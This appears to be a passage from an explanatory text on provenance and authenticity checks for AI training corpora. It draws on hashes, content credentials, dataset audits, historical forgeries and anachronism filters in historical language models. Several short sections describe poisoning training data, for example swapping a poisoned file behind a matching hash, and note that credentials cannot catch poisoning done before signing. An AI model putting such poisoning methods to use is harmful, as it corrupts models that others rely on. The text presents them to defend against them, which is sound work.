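For digital files, a developer can keep the kind of inventory that would have settled the arguments at Kew. The basic tool is a cryptographic hash, a function that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always produces the same string, and changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different string.

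A developer who receives a collection from a library computes a hash for each document and stores the list where people with access to the corpus cannot edit it. Before training, the developer computes the hashes again and compares them with the list. A different hash means the document has been altered, and a document with no entry was added later. A list made before the letters were planted in the 12 files at Kew would have exposed every added letter without any study of the typewriters used.

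The method works only if nobody can make a false file that matches an existing hash. With an ideal 256-bit hash, an attacker would need about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, far more than any computer could make. An attacker who can choose both files needs only about 2¹²⁸ attempts to make two that share a hash, which is still out of reach. This easier attack matters because a contributor could prepare a harmless file and a poisoned one with the same hash, offer the harmless one for inspection, and swap in the poisoned one afterwards. MD5, an older function that many archives still use, no longer prevents this attack, though it is still good enough for catching accidental damage.

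A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed since somebody computed the first hash, so a file that was already forged by then will still match. A hash that doesn't match doesn't show how much has changed, and the changes may be innocent. Removing page numbers from a scanned book alters its hash, just as rewriting a chapter does. Murray and Sternfeld note that such checks lost their value once people copied files or made new versions of them. A developer who cleans text therefore has to compute a new hash after each step and record which earlier file the new one came from.

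Timestamps use a digital signature to attach a date to a file. The signer has a secret private key and a matching public key that anyone may have. Software makes the signature from the private key and the file's hash, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the hash. To get a signed timestamp, a developer sends the hash, but not the file, to a timestamping service. The service adds the time from its own clock, signs the combination and sends it back.

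If the service is honest and has kept its key secret, the timestamp proves that the file existed by the stated time, but not how much earlier the text was written. A timestamp can be very useful for modern text, because a corpus timestamped in 2021 cannot contain anything written by ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. It is much less useful for old text, because a diary that a library scans in 2026 gets a 2026 timestamp whether the diarist wrote it in 1850 or a forger wrote it in 1975.

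An archive could also quietly replace both a file and its hash. To prevent this, Project ARCHANGEL, which ran from 2017 to 2019 with the UK National Archives as a partner, had several institutions maintain a shared blockchain ledger of hashes that no member could rewrite alone. Murray and Sternfeld report that the team tested one version on a small collection of videos, with a limit of 256 minutes because of the size of the ledger's blocks. They consider the approach feasible but expensive, since every participating institution needs staff and equipment to run it.

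### How a content credential works

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe and Microsoft, publishes a technical standard that joins hashes, signatures and a written history into one package, called a Content Credential. Its designers had photographs and video chiefly in mind. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* explains how to apply it to a training dataset. In outline, the steps are these:

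1. The developer computes a hash for each file and lists it beside the file's address.
2. The developer adds statements about the dataset, which the standard calls assertions. They record where the files are, what type of data they contain, and which earlier files, or ingredients, went into them. An ingredient can have a credential of its own.
3. Software binds the statements to the hashes and signs the result with the developer's private key. A certificate links that key to a named organisation. The signed package is called a manifest.
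4. A photograph can hold the manifest inside its own file. Existing text datasets generally cannot, so the developer stores it in a separate "sidecar" file that points to the data.
5. A later user recomputes the hashes, checks the signature, and checks the certificate against a list of trusted ones.

The ingredients let a credential describe a chain of custody. A cleaned corpus can point back to the raw text, which can point back to the library's scans. Developers can also issue separate credentials for the training and testing parts of a dataset. This helps because an attacker can influence a model by changing how a dataset is divided or the order in which the model trains on it. However, the guidance's worked example has one video file for each of three parts, while a text corpus can hold hundreds of millions of documents.

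A valid credential proves that the holder of a particular key signed statements about particular files, and that neither the statements nor the files have changed since. It does not prove that the statements were true. If the National Archives had scanned one of its planted letters in 2004 and issued a credential for the scan, the credential would still pass every check today. It would correctly record that the letter came from Kew, but it would not show that someone had planted the letter there.

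C2PA's guidance presents credentials as a protection against data poisoning, but they protect only against poisoning that happens after the developer signs the data. If a web crawler collected 250 poisoned pages the day before, the developer will sign them along with everything else.

Credentials can also go missing or be made with a stolen key. FADGI's *TCR4CAP* (2026), draft recommendations from a group of American federal agencies that includes the Library of Congress and the Smithsonian, describes the complete removal of provenance data as the most common form of tampering. The removal is often unintentional, as when a social media site re-encodes an image or a user takes a screenshot. Copying text into a new file also leaves the sidecar behind. A missing credential is therefore no sign of forgery, particularly as almost no existing text has one. A thief who steals a signing key can produce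 credentials that pass every standard check until somebody revokes the certificate.

Murray and Sternfeld think credentials are valuable to libraries mainly because they can record what AI software has done to a file at any stage, and an outside trust service can verify that record. They expect this to help most when a file leaves the library, because the credential can carry a checkable statement that the file came from a trusted repository. They also fear that users will take a valid credential as an endorsement of the content. Those users would be trusting a file because of its signature, much as documents at Kew were trusted because of the building that held them.

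### How much provenance AI datasets carry

A credential is only as informative as the developer's knowledge of the data, which audits suggest is often poor. The best evidence concerns licences, which set the terms for using a dataset. A licence doesn't show that a text is authentic, but establishing the right one requires tracing the dataset back to its creators, so errors in licences give a rough idea of how well other facts about the dataset's origin have been preserved.

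In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced 1,858 text datasets from 44 popular collections that developers use for fine-tuning. The team, which included lawyers and machine-learning researchers, searched papers and original repositories for the licence each dataset's creators had chosen, then compared these licences with the labels on three sites where developers look for data.

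| Site | Labels with no licence stated | Labels that matched the audit | Labels more permissive than the audit's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 43% | 29% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 35% | 27% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 54% | 16% |

The team's research cut the share with no known licence to about 30 percent, so much of the missing information still existed and nobody had copied it across. The researchers attribute many of the wrong labels to contributors who took the licence for a project's software to be the licence for its data. They also had volunteers go through about 500 academic papers to find where the text had originally come from, because repeated repackaging had obscured the sources. For 7 percent of the datasets, they could record the source only as an undisclosed part of the web.

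In *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) found the problem especially severe in "datasets of datasets", which combine hundreds of earlier collections. They concluded that there are only partial solutions for data provenance, in which they include C2PA, and no complete system. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video*, a 2024 follow-up, extended the audit to the terms attached to a dataset's sources, including the models that generated synthetic data. A developer worried about hidden traits passing from one model to another may find the name of the generating model more useful than the licence.

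Losses continue after a dataset's release. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) followed 124,278 chains from a dataset on Hugging Face, through a model trained on it, to an application on GitHub. Their main audit covered the chains in which the dataset, model and application each had a common permissive licence. These licences allow almost any use as long as the licence text and copyright notice stay with the work, so the team searched the files for both.

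Of the datasets, 96.5 percent lacked the licence text their own label referred to, and only 2.3 percent had both the text and a notice. Even when a dataset had both, fewer than 28 percent of the models trained on it kept its notice. Among applications built on properly documented models, fewer than 6 percent kept the model's notice. The applications documented their own licences much better, with 74.2 percent including both the text and a notice, so programmers do have the habit of keeping such records, but it seems not to have spread to data.

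A copyright notice is one of the easiest pieces of provenance to preserve, since it is a few lines of text that nobody needs to interpret. If most developers drop it, they are unlikely to keep a full list of previous holders. This inference is limited because both audits cover openly shared datasets, and Mahari and colleagues looked only at data for fine-tuning. A large company may keep better records of its private corpus, though outsiders cannot check.

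Some descriptions are wrong from the start. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) reports two cases in which a dataset's description implied that native speakers had written the material, but its methods section contradicted this. Anyone who read both passages could have caught the error, which no hash would have revealed. The paper recommends that creators check the description against the methods section before publication, and that anyone who merges existing collections disclose the full chain of sources.

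### What a custody record for a corpus could contain

Mahari and colleagues propose recording such a chain in a Data Provenance Card, which works like a bibliography, with structured entries for sources, creators, licences and time of collection. When developers merge two datasets, they can merge the cards too, which is hard to do with the long prose descriptions many datasets have now.

FADGI's draft, published for comment in August 2026, describes four levels an institution might move through to produce provenance records that it can test. At the first level, the institution works out what provenance information it needs. At the second it assigns responsibilities and builds the work into its routines, and at the third it requires standard formats. At the fourth it checks that the system works, for instance by altering a test file to see whether anyone detects the change. The draft is too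 new for anyone to know how well this works in practice.

The recommendations also separate AI-assisted, AI-modified and AI-generated material. Help with OCR counts as assistance because the software isn't supposed to change the meaning. This may be too lenient for historical text, because the developers of talkie found transcription systems inserting modern facts. An institution would have to compare the output with the page image to know which label applies. Recording the software's name and version is safer, because a developer can then find every affected book if a fault is discovered later.

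For AI attribution, FADGI asks institutions to distinguish information they have verified, assertions from an identified source, and information that nobody can independently verify. A developer could label every field in a corpus this way. For a scanned book, the file's hash would count as verified. The publication year would usually be an assertion by the library that catalogued the book, which may be wrong. An anonymous uploader's claim that a text is a letter from 1943 would count as unverifiable. Before its exposure, the Mallet letter would have counted as an assertion by the National Archives, so a developer would at least have known that nobody had yet examined the letter itself.

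## Examining ink, paper and handwriting, and what scanning removes

A forgery can have a complete record of custody, so examiners also study the document itself. They test it for anything newer than its claimed date, such as a synthetic fibre or traces of artificial ageing. To do this, they need to know what the document contains and when people first used each material or process. If the paper of a letter dated 1850 contains a fibre not made before 1950, nobody wrote on that sheet in 1850. If all its materials existed in 1850, someone could have written the letter then, but a forger could also have written it last year on old paper.

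Writing tools can help date a document roughly. According to Time's *Hitler's Forged Diaries*, people wrote only with quills until steel pens appeared in 1780, and a microscope shows which of the two made a stroke. The article also describes a collector's sheet with the signatures of all 56 signers of the Declaration of Independence. A hurricane left it under water for five days, but the signatures stayed clear because they were in iron-gall ink, the usual ink of the period, made from oak-gall extract and iron salts. Anyone with an old recipe can make this ink, so passing the test did not prove the document genuine, although the article treats it as proof.

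A fake that passes a test can badly mislead experts. In 2005 a New York bookshop offered a copy of *Sidereus Nuncius*, Galileo's short 1610 book about his telescope observations, with pictures of the moon supposedly painted by Galileo. A team of scholars and scientists published two volumes about this copy, then a third that corrected the first two, because the book was a fake. WOTech's *Non-destructive testing methods cannot securely expose fake art* describes how BAM, the German federal institute for materials research, tested the book's paper and ink against a copy in Graz that scholars consider authentic, and found little or no difference.

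The researchers had agreed not to take samples because they thought the book was unique. That ruled out the tests most likely to expose the forgery, including radiocarbon dating, which measures how much radioactive carbon remains in once-living material. Their other instruments could not show whether the printer's ink was modern, since old and new inks both consist mainly of carbon and an organic binder.

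### The Hitler diaries

In April 1982 two journalists from the West German magazine *Stern* visited the Federal Archives to ask for papers on Rudolf Hess's flight to Britain. They showed Josef Henke, the archivist responsible for Nazi party records, several loose sheets that seemed to be in Adolf Hitler's handwriting. According to Henke, in *Revealing the Forged Hitler Diaries*, the journalists did not mention any diaries. Their colleague Gerd Heidemann was then buying Hitler diaries, eventually sixty volumes, from Konrad Kujau, a professional forger of Hitler memorabilia. *Stern* eventually paid 9.3 million marks for them.

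The sheets had no file marks or other link to a government or party office, so Henke could not check them against related records. He advised *Stern* to consult handwriting and scientific experts. The criminal police of Rhineland-Palatinate examined three originals and a copy and concluded in May 1982 that the writing seemed to be Hitler's. Two other experts, Max Frei-Sulzer from Switzerland and Ordway Hilton from the United States, agreed.

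The experts were misled partly by the samples with which they compared the sheets. Dummies' *Faking Hitler's Diaries* says that Frei-Sulzer and Hilton had samples from the same source as the diaries. The Irish Times' *The Hitler Diaries* (2023) reports that the documents *Stern* had cited as confirmation were also Kujau's fakes. The two men were probably right to say that one person had written both sets of papers, but that person was Kujau.

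Forged exemplars can't be the whole explanation, because Henke says the police also received real Hitler autographs from the Federal Archives. The police had little writing to judge, and Henke thought the imitation of Hitler's hand was a masterpiece. But Kenneth Rendell, an American manuscript dealer who saw a volume in 1983, thought the signatures were terrible. EBSCO's *Hitler Diaries hoax* also mentions handwriting analyses that found clear discrepancies from authenticated samples. *Stern*'s secrecy made the experts' work harder because they received single sheets instead of whole volumes. Hilton was also unable to read German.

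Henke also wanted a technical check. In July 1982 the Federal Criminal Police Office received nine of the supposed originals, along with authentic documents for comparison. Almost nine months later its expert, Louis Ferdinand Werner, told Henke and Heidemann that at least one sheet might contain whiteners unknown in Hitler's lifetime. Paper makers add whiteners to make paper look brighter, and these chemicals glow blue under an ultraviolet lamp. Before deciding, Werner wanted the opinion of a Bayer chemist who was an authority on when such papers went into production, since finding a whitener proves nothing until somebody has established when manufacturers began to use it.

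*Stern* announced the diaries on 22 April 1983 without waiting for the answer, and held a press conference three days later. The British historian Hugh Trevor-Roper had by then endorsed them in *The Times*, partly because he had heard, wrongly, that chemical tests had shown the paper was pre-war.

*Stern* now let Henke choose three volumes for examination and soon sent four more. The police office and the federal materials-testing agency in Berlin found that the paper, binding and ink differed in age, and that none came from the 1930s or early 1940s. Dummies identifies the whitener as blankophor, dates it to 1954, and reports viscose and polyester threads in the bindings.

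Henke and his colleague Klaus Oldenhage began reading the diaries on the weekend of 30 April, working separately so that neither would influence the other. The diaries covered more than twelve years without a single corrected word, although Hitler disliked writing. A newspaper reader of the time would have known almost everything in them, and the entries on the outbreak of war left out every secret decision that historians later found in the archives. Henke thought this was suspicious but not proof, so the two men looked for factual errors.

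The diary contains many errors. An entry for 19 January 1934 mentions a law that no one ever issued. On 9 January 1934 the diarist describes trying to talk President Hindenburg out of sparing Marinus van der Lubbe, the Dutchman whom the Nazis blamed for the Reichstag fire, but Reich Chancellery records show that Hindenburg had already refused the plea for mercy three days earlier. An entry for June 1934 calls Franz Gürtner "Reich and Prussian Minister of Justice", a title that came into official use only that October.

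The four later volumes showed that Kujau had copied much of his material from the Nazi party newspaper and from a post-war edition of Hitler's speeches by Max Domarus, including many of their mistakes. He also misread these sources. Domarus correctly records a telegram of August 1937 in which Hitler congratulated the general Ritter von Epp on the fiftieth anniversary of his joining the army. In the diary, Epp congratulates Hitler on that anniversary, which is impossible because Hitler was only 48.

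The archive announced on 6 May that the diaries were forgeries. Henke admits that the scholarly task was not very difficult and says any historian who knew the period could have done it.

### When the exemplars are forged

Comparing two documents can show that they probably have the same origin, but this supports the authenticity of one only if the other is genuine. Once experts have accepted a forgery, they can use it as an exemplar to judge the forger's next one, so each accepted forgery makes another easier to pass off.

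In the early 1980s, the American document dealer Mark Hofmann deliberately planted forgeries among the papers that experts used for comparison. *The Forgery Murders* (Plummer, 1995) describes how he would forge a group of related papers, plant them for others to find, and then produce a new document, which experts authenticated by comparing it with the earlier ones. His best-known forgery, the Salamander Letter, gave an embarrassing account of the origins of Mormonism and bore the name of Martin Harris, an early follower of the movement's founder, Joseph Smith. Experts compared the letter's handwriting with a poem that Hofmann had forged and put in a prayer book once owned by Harris.

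Developers make similar comparisons when they filter text. They train a classifier to tell documents they trust, often called "known good" text, from other documents, then keep whatever resembles the trusted set. When OpenAI filtered web pages for GPT-3 in 2020, for example, its trusted set included Wikipedia and books. Developers use such filters to select for quality rather than authenticity, but they could build a filter for authenticity the same way.

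Suppose a developer trains a classifier on 1,000 letters from the 1850s, 50 of them written by a single forger. Because all 1,000 are labelled genuine, the forger's favourite phrases become signs of a genuine letter, and the classifier will tend to accept his other forgeries. If the developer adds the newly accepted letters to the trusted set and trains again, the forger's share may grow.

The usual test of a classifier would not reveal this. A developer holds back some of the labelled letters, perhaps a tenth, and checks how many the model classifies correctly. That tenth will contain about five of the forgeries, also labelled "genuine", and each one the model classifies as genuine will count as a success, so the measured accuracy could be excellent.

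Holding letters back by source would probably work better. The developer would train the classifier without any letters from one dealer or donor, then see whether it accepts that person's letters. A high rejection rate would identify letters to examine more closely, though it would not prove forgery, because the dealer might specialise in unusual writers. The test requires a record of where each exemplar came from. It also helps to choose exemplars whose provenance is unconnected to the documents under test, which *Stern* failed to do.

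### Three forgeries and the tests that exposed them

The investigators who caught Hofmann used the origins of his documents in much the same way. In October 1985 two bombs killed Steve Christensen and Kathy Sheets in Salt Lake City, and a third injured Hofmann in his own car. Detectives came to suspect him of making all three, but prosecutors wanted a motive. George Throckmorton, Utah's forensic document examiner, thought that no honest dealer could have found so many valuable documents, and he persuaded the detectives to let him examine them.

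Hofmann had studied how laboratories catch forgers. According to Plummer, he wrote on blank pages from old books and burned old paper to get soot for his ink, so the carbon would pass a dating test. He also ironed and baked the finished documents and treated the ink with household chemicals to make it look old. The examiners therefore had little chance of finding a modern ingredient.

Throckmorton and a colleague, William Flynn, noticed under magnification that some of the ink had cracked like alligator skin. They sorted documents from the Mormon Church's archives into cracked and uncracked before checking where each had come from. All the cracked documents traced back to Hofmann. Next they made ink from old recipes. The ink cracked only when it contained gum arabic, a plant gum that binds ink to the page, and they bathed the finished writing in ammonia and hydrogen peroxide. Investigators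 had found both chemicals on Hofmann's worktable. Throckmorton and Flynn also ruled out storage conditions and conservation treatments as causes of the cracking.

Another examiner, Roderick McNeil, estimated how long the ink had been on the paper. Iron from ink spreads slowly sideways through the fibres for about 22 years after someone writes, and a scanning Auger microscope can map how far it has gone. In Hofmann's documents the iron had moved only a short distance, which meant he had written them within the past few years. Throckmorton and Flynn eventually found proof of forgery in more than 100 documents, and Hofmann pleaded guilty to murder and fraud in 1987.

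Examiners had missed some of his mistakes because they saw one document at a time. Three letters that Joseph Smith had supposedly written from the same prison differed in ink, paper and pen, but different experts had authenticated them.

Evidence from paper and type exposed an earlier forger, Thomas James Wise, one of England's most respected book collectors. From the late 1880s he had pamphlets printed with false early dates and sold them as unknown first editions of Victorian authors. The best known is an edition of Elizabeth Barrett Browning's *Sonnets from the Portuguese* marked "Reading, 1847", three years before the poems' accepted first publication. The booksellers John Carter and Graham Pollard revealed the fraud in 1934 in *An Enquiry into the Nature of Certain Nineteenth Century Pamphlets*.

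The booksellers Carter and Pollard used the history of papermaking to check the pamphlets' dates. British mills made printing paper mainly from rags until they began adding esparto grass in 1861 and chemically treated wood pulp in the 1870s. Under a microscope, the paper of the sonnets dated 1847 showed fibres of chemical wood. Some of the pamphlets also used type that was too recent for their printed dates. In older founts, the hook of the letter *f* overhangs its metal body and breaks easily, but these pamphlets used a design from about 1880 without the overhang. An odd question mark in the same type helped Carter and Pollard identify the printer as Richard Clay and Sons, a firm that had worked for Wise.

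Wise also wrote standard bibliographies of the authors he forged and listed many of the pamphlets in them, so a collector who looked up a purchase was often relying on the forger's own word. If one of these pamphlets entered a training corpus, a model would probably learn little that was false from it, since the poems are Barrett Browning's and only the imprint is wrong.

The third case is the Vinland Map, which appears to be a world map from the fifteenth century, before Columbus, and shows part of North America. A Connecticut dealer bought it for $3,500 in 1957. According to Yale Daily News' *Yale releases new study proving — again — that the so-called oldest*, the price rose to nearly $300,000 after the dealer linked the map's handwriting to another medieval manuscript. The donor who bought it for Yale wanted secrecy until a book about it was ready, so only three scholars worked to authenticate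 it, and they could not consult specialists.

In the 1970s, analysts found that the map's ink contained anatase, a form of titanium dioxide that manufacturers first sold as a pigment in the 1920s. Each test covered a spot only a few thousandths of a millimetre across, and the map's defenders objected that testing ink elsewhere might have given different results. Titanium also occurs naturally in clay, which can get onto parchment during preparation.

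Yale's 2021 study answered both objections. Its researchers scanned the entire map with X-rays, which make each element give off radiation at characteristic energies, and found titanium wherever there was ink. Richard Hark, a conservation scientist on the team, told Strachan (2022) in *Analytical Mythbusting* that they also examined 50 fifteenth-century inks and found at most tiny amounts of titanium. The map's lines contained no iron, so its maker had not used iron-gall ink, the usual medieval kind. On the back, someone had written in titanium ink over an older iron-gall inscription, apparently to link the map with a genuine manuscript.

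The map's parchment is from the fifteenth century, so a test of the parchment alone would have made the forgery look genuine. The study took at least 100 hours on one sheet. By then, historians had objected for decades to the map's Latin and its suspiciously accurate depiction of Greenland.

### How often handwriting examiners are right

Handwriting comparison failed in the diaries case, but one failure is little evidence of how reliable it usually is. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons* (Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest test so far, run by a team mainly from the FBI Laboratory and the research company Noblis. The team asked 86 practising examiners to make up to 100 comparisons each. Each comparison included one questioned sample, usually about half a page long, and up to five samples by a known writer. Examiners worked from digital images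 at 300 pixels per inch and did not know how many pairs matched. For the pairs that did not match, the researchers chose writers with similar handwriting and left out easy cases.

The examiners gave one of five answers. The table shows how often they gave each one, based on 6,576 decisions.

| Examiner's answer | When the known writer had written the sample | When someone else had |
|---|---|---|
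| The known writer wrote it | 54.0% | 3.1% |
| Probably wrote it | 34.3% | 4.8% |
| No conclusion | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| Probably did not write it | 2.1% | 47.8% |
| Did not write it | 1.1% | 29.6% |

Hicklin and colleagues call the 3.1 percent a false positive rate because the examiner has found a match that isn't there. In a test of authenticity, that mistake means accepting a false document. An archivist would use "false positive" for rejecting a genuine document, which corresponds to the 1.1 percent that Hicklin and colleagues call false negatives.

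The 3.1 percent figure is disputed. In *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates* (2022), the psychologist Jeff Kukucka points out that it includes answers of "no conclusion" in the total. Leaving them out raises it to 3.6 percent. Counting wrong "probably" answers as errors raises it to 8.2 percent, and restricting the count to examiners who finished every comparison raises it to 9.1 percent. In *Reply to Kukucka* (2022), Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues respond that "no conclusion" does not count as a correct answer either, and that examiners use "probably" deliberately to express weaker evidence. Which figure to use depends on how the examiner's answer will be used. If a developer plans to keep every document that an examiner calls probably genuine, the 8.2 percent figure is more relevant.

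Training affected the results, partly by making examiners more cautious. Examiners who had at least two years of formal supervised training, and had not testified in court before finishing it, gave a definite answer in 35 percent of comparisons. The others did so in 60 percent, so they had more right answers and more wrong ones. When the well-trained group said that the known writer had written a sample, they were right 95.2 percent of the time, compared with 89.6 percent for the rest. Years of experience made no detectable difference.

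Eight of the 86 examiners made more than half of the false matches. Examiners falsely matched twins' handwriting 8.7 percent of the time. They rated most of the comparisons they falsely matched as easy or very easy, so their confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. In some conditions, more exemplars helped, as did exemplars with the same wording as the questioned text. There was no sign that cursive led to more errors than printing.

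A second opinion should catch most false matches. When one examiner wrongly declared a match, another examiner of the same pair did so only 7.9 percent of the time. Kukucka replies that second examiners in real casework often know the first one's answer. A second examiner also offers much less protection if the mistake is in the material that both receive. In the Hitler diaries case, Frei-Sulzer and Hilton worked separately, but both received forged handwriting samples for comparison.

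These rates apply to natural handwriting, and the study included no signatures. None of the writers was trying to imitate someone else, as Kujau did, so examiners may do worse against a skilled forger. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* describes an earlier experiment by Bird and colleagues on a related skill, telling genuine writing from disguised writing. Professional examiners were right in 73 percent of trials and wrong in 4 percent, and gave no conclusion in the rest. Novices were right in 80 percent and wrong in 12 percent. The experts' advantage came mainly from giving no conclusion when the evidence was weak, and the guide notes that researchers could tell novices to do the same.

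### What remains after scanning

Examiners cannot run chemical tests on a page image, but the image keeps the shapes of the writing, so examiners in the handwriting study could work from images. Too few of them took part in a planned test with physical samples for the study to show how much accuracy examiners lose by working from images.

OCR then removes the letter shapes. It is designed to convert every form of a letter to the same character code, so the overhanging *f* and the later *f* in Wise's pamphlets both become a plain "f". Software that transcribes handwriting likewise removes the differences between Hitler's handwriting and Kujau's. Better OCR cannot solve the problem, because even a perfect transcription would lose this evidence.

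| Test | Original object | Page image | Plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry of paper and ink (whiteners, titanium, wood fibres) | Yes | No | No |
| Radiocarbon dating | Yes, if the owner allows sampling | No | No |
| Glow under ultraviolet light | Yes | Only if someone photographed it under ultraviolet light | No |
| Cracks in ink; spread of iron | Yes, with a microscope | No, at ordinary resolution | No |
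| Binding threads | Yes | Rarely visible, and their chemistry is lost | No |
| Handwriting comparison | Yes | Yes | No |
| Typeface and printing faults | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Layout, crossings-out and added notes | Yes | Mostly | Only if the transcriber recorded them |
| Errors of fact, wrong titles and copied passages | Yes | Yes | Yes, apart from OCR errors |

The last row covers the kind of evidence Henke and Oldenhage found in the diaries, which is almost all that a developer with a text-only corpus has left. It would be of little use against Wise's edition of the sonnets, because the poems in it are genuine. It would help more with Hofmann's documents, though less than it did with the diaries. Jerald and Sandra Tanner, critics of Mormonism whose case the Salamander Letter would have helped, declared it a forgery in 1984, before Throckmorton had seen the ink. Other experts accepted the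 letter, and only laboratory work settled the matter.

Keeping page images would preserve the evidence of handwriting, type and layout. It would also let an examiner check whether a suspicious word is on the page or came from the transcription software. A developer could link each text to its page images and inspect them only when the wording raises a doubt. If the images did not settle it, an examiner could go back to the library's copy and run chemical tests, unless scanning had destroyed the book.

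Image quality also limits what an examiner can see. At 300 pixels per inch, each pixel covers about 0.08 millimetres, so a pen stroke is only a few pixels wide and fine cracks in the ink disappear. Many libraries also store pages of text in pure black and white to save space. An examiner could compare the letters in such an image, but could not see that one digit is darker than those beside it. A darker digit led an archivist at the US National Archives to suspect the date on Lincoln's pardon.

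## Dating a text from its language and its catalogue record

Scanning preserves a text's wording, apart from OCR errors, and the text often comes with a catalogue record. A developer who has neither the original paper nor the page images can still use these to check whether anyone could have written the text on the date it bears. Historians have used vocabulary to answer such questions for almost six centuries, and developers of historical language models now use programs to do the same for millions of pages.

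### Valla's case against the Donation of Constantine

In the Donation, the emperor Constantine gives Pope Sylvester I control of Italy and the western provinces in gratitude for being cured of leprosy. Lorenzo Valla attacked it in 1440, while working for Alfonso of Aragon, a king with territorial claims in Italy. Roger Pearse (2001), in *The Donation of Constantine and the critique of Lorenzo Valla*, examined each of Valla's arguments to see which still hold.

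Some of the best clues to a text's date are single words. The Donation of Constantine puts "satraps" first among the emperor's nobles, but no Roman official of the fourth century had that title, and people in Rome only began to use it for senior officials in the middle of the eighth. The Donation also lists Constantinople among the patriarchal sees, the highest-ranking bishoprics, at a time when the city had neither that rank nor that name. And it makes the clergy of Rome "patricians and consuls", though there were only two consuls at a time under Constantine. Consuls were a whole social class in early medieval Rome, when historians think the forger was at work.

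Valla found factual errors as well as errors of language. The document describes the emperor's diadem as gold, but a real one was made of cloth. The text also says that Constantine laid the signed page on the body of St Peter, and Valla asked how the page could already record this. He recalled asking a similar question as a boy, about how Job could have written the Book of Job when it mentions his death.

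At least one of Valla's arguments fails. He claimed that Constantine had made his gifts to an earlier pope, but Pearse points out that Valla's evidence for this was another forged document.

### What a late word proves

If nobody in Rome called officials satraps before about 750, the line of the Donation that uses the word can't be older than that. The newest datable word in a passage sets the earliest date the passage could have reached its present form. It doesn't set a latest date, since a writer in 1400 could have used the same word.

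As with ink and paper, finding no anachronisms in a document's language is only weak evidence that it is genuine. A forger who knew the Roman offices could have written "prefects" where this one wrote "satraps".

An examiner can also be wrong in judging that a word is too late for a text's claimed date. "First recorded use" means first in the surviving texts that somebody has searched, so an older example may turn up. A copyist may also have introduced the word. Pearse concedes that "satraps" could be a corruption of the text. Valla's case holds up against this objection because he found so many errors of different kinds. A careless scribe could turn one title into another, but is unlikely to have also invented a gold diadem and a class of consuls.

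The third difficulty is that a genuine text can contain a late passage. The Donation reached many readers this way. It appears in some manuscripts of the *Decretum*, a twelfth-century collection of church law by the monk Gratian, but not in all of them. The manuscripts that include it put it under the heading "Palea", a label for added material, which also appears in the text printed with the 1922 edition of Valla's *Discourse on the Forgery of the Alleged Donation of Constantine*. Valla argued from this that the chapter was not part of Gratian's work. Pearse agrees that a later editor added it, but notes that this does not show the Donation is false.

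Most training corpora have one date field for each document. A book with an added chapter needs at least two.

### Filtering the corpora of talkie and TypewriterLM

Talkie's corpus stops at the end of 1930 because American copyright has expired on works up to then. Levine and colleagues kept mainly to English, partly because they are native speakers and checking the results requires deep familiarity with the source documents. Valla relied on the same kind of familiarity, and a program that imitates his method needs someone who can tell when it is wrong.

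Their program looked for anachronistic n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. Runs are more informative than single words because old words can form a new phrase. "United" and "nations" are both centuries old, but a document that repeatedly mentions "the United Nations Security Council" is not from 1920. Short phrases are riskier to filter on. Mark Twain wrote of "a new deal" in 1889, so a filter that deleted every book containing those words would delete *A Connecticut Yankee in King Arthur's Court*.

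The filter let through a good deal about later events. Levine and colleagues report that Talkie learned about Roosevelt and the New Deal, as well as some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

Levine and colleagues have published little about how the classifier works or which documents it missed, but they say it judges whole documents. That is probably a weakness when later text has been inserted into an older document. Suppose a 400-page novel from 1890 has a three-page introduction from 1955. The introduction's few modern phrases make up so little of the book that its score may be low enough to pass. If the score is too high, the developer loses the entire novel because of the introduction. OCR errors can also hide late text, because a misread "Roosevclt" matches nothing on the list. Levine and colleagues are working on more advanced classifiers.

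TypewriterLM's developers relied more on the catalogue of the Harvard books, which made up nearly 98 percent of their corpus. Luo and colleagues wrote rules that removed library stamps, web addresses, leftover web-page code and the credits of modern editors, but no rule dated the prose itself. Because the dates came from the catalogue, the corpus included late volumes of series that had begun before 1913.

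The team found potential sources for two of TypewriterLM's answers. The answer about Czechoslovakia may come from *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882, although the answer gives November 27, 1918, as the date Czechoslovakia became a republic and the passage in the series gives October 18. The answer about the Civil Rights Act may come from the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which began in 1789. The first version of the model produced that answer, and the second version does not repeat it exactly. A third answer, about the founding of the International Labour Organization in 1919, has no known source.

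A text search would have caught both volumes, because the passages mention 1918 and 1964 as numerals. A program could list every volume in which years after 1913 appear often. It would also list some innocent books, such as Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward*, a novel of 1888 set in the year 2000, so someone would have to check the results. Catalogue dates and dates inferred from wording go wrong for different reasons, and a volume on which they disagree by 175 years is worth inspecting.

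### Re-dating 14,934 Chinese books

*Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a 983-million-parameter model trained on classical Chinese, with a cutoff of 1840, the conventional start of modern Chinese history. The books came from Daizhige and Kanripo, two open collections that arrange texts by subject and give a dynasty at best, whereas TypewriterLM's developers had a catalogue that gave years. Many of the files are transcripts of twentieth-century scholarly editions, with the editor's notes mixed into the old text. Vocabulary is also less helpful than it was to Valla, because literary Chinese changed so slowly that a preface of 1890 looks much like one of 1790.

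Liu's first method labeled each book with the first dynasty name in its opening lines. This caused errors because some dynasty names are also surnames. The program read the surname in the *Collected Works of Liang Qichao*, a writer who died in 1929, as the Liang dynasty, which ruled from 502 to 557. It made a similar mistake with a personal name containing the character for the Yuan dynasty.

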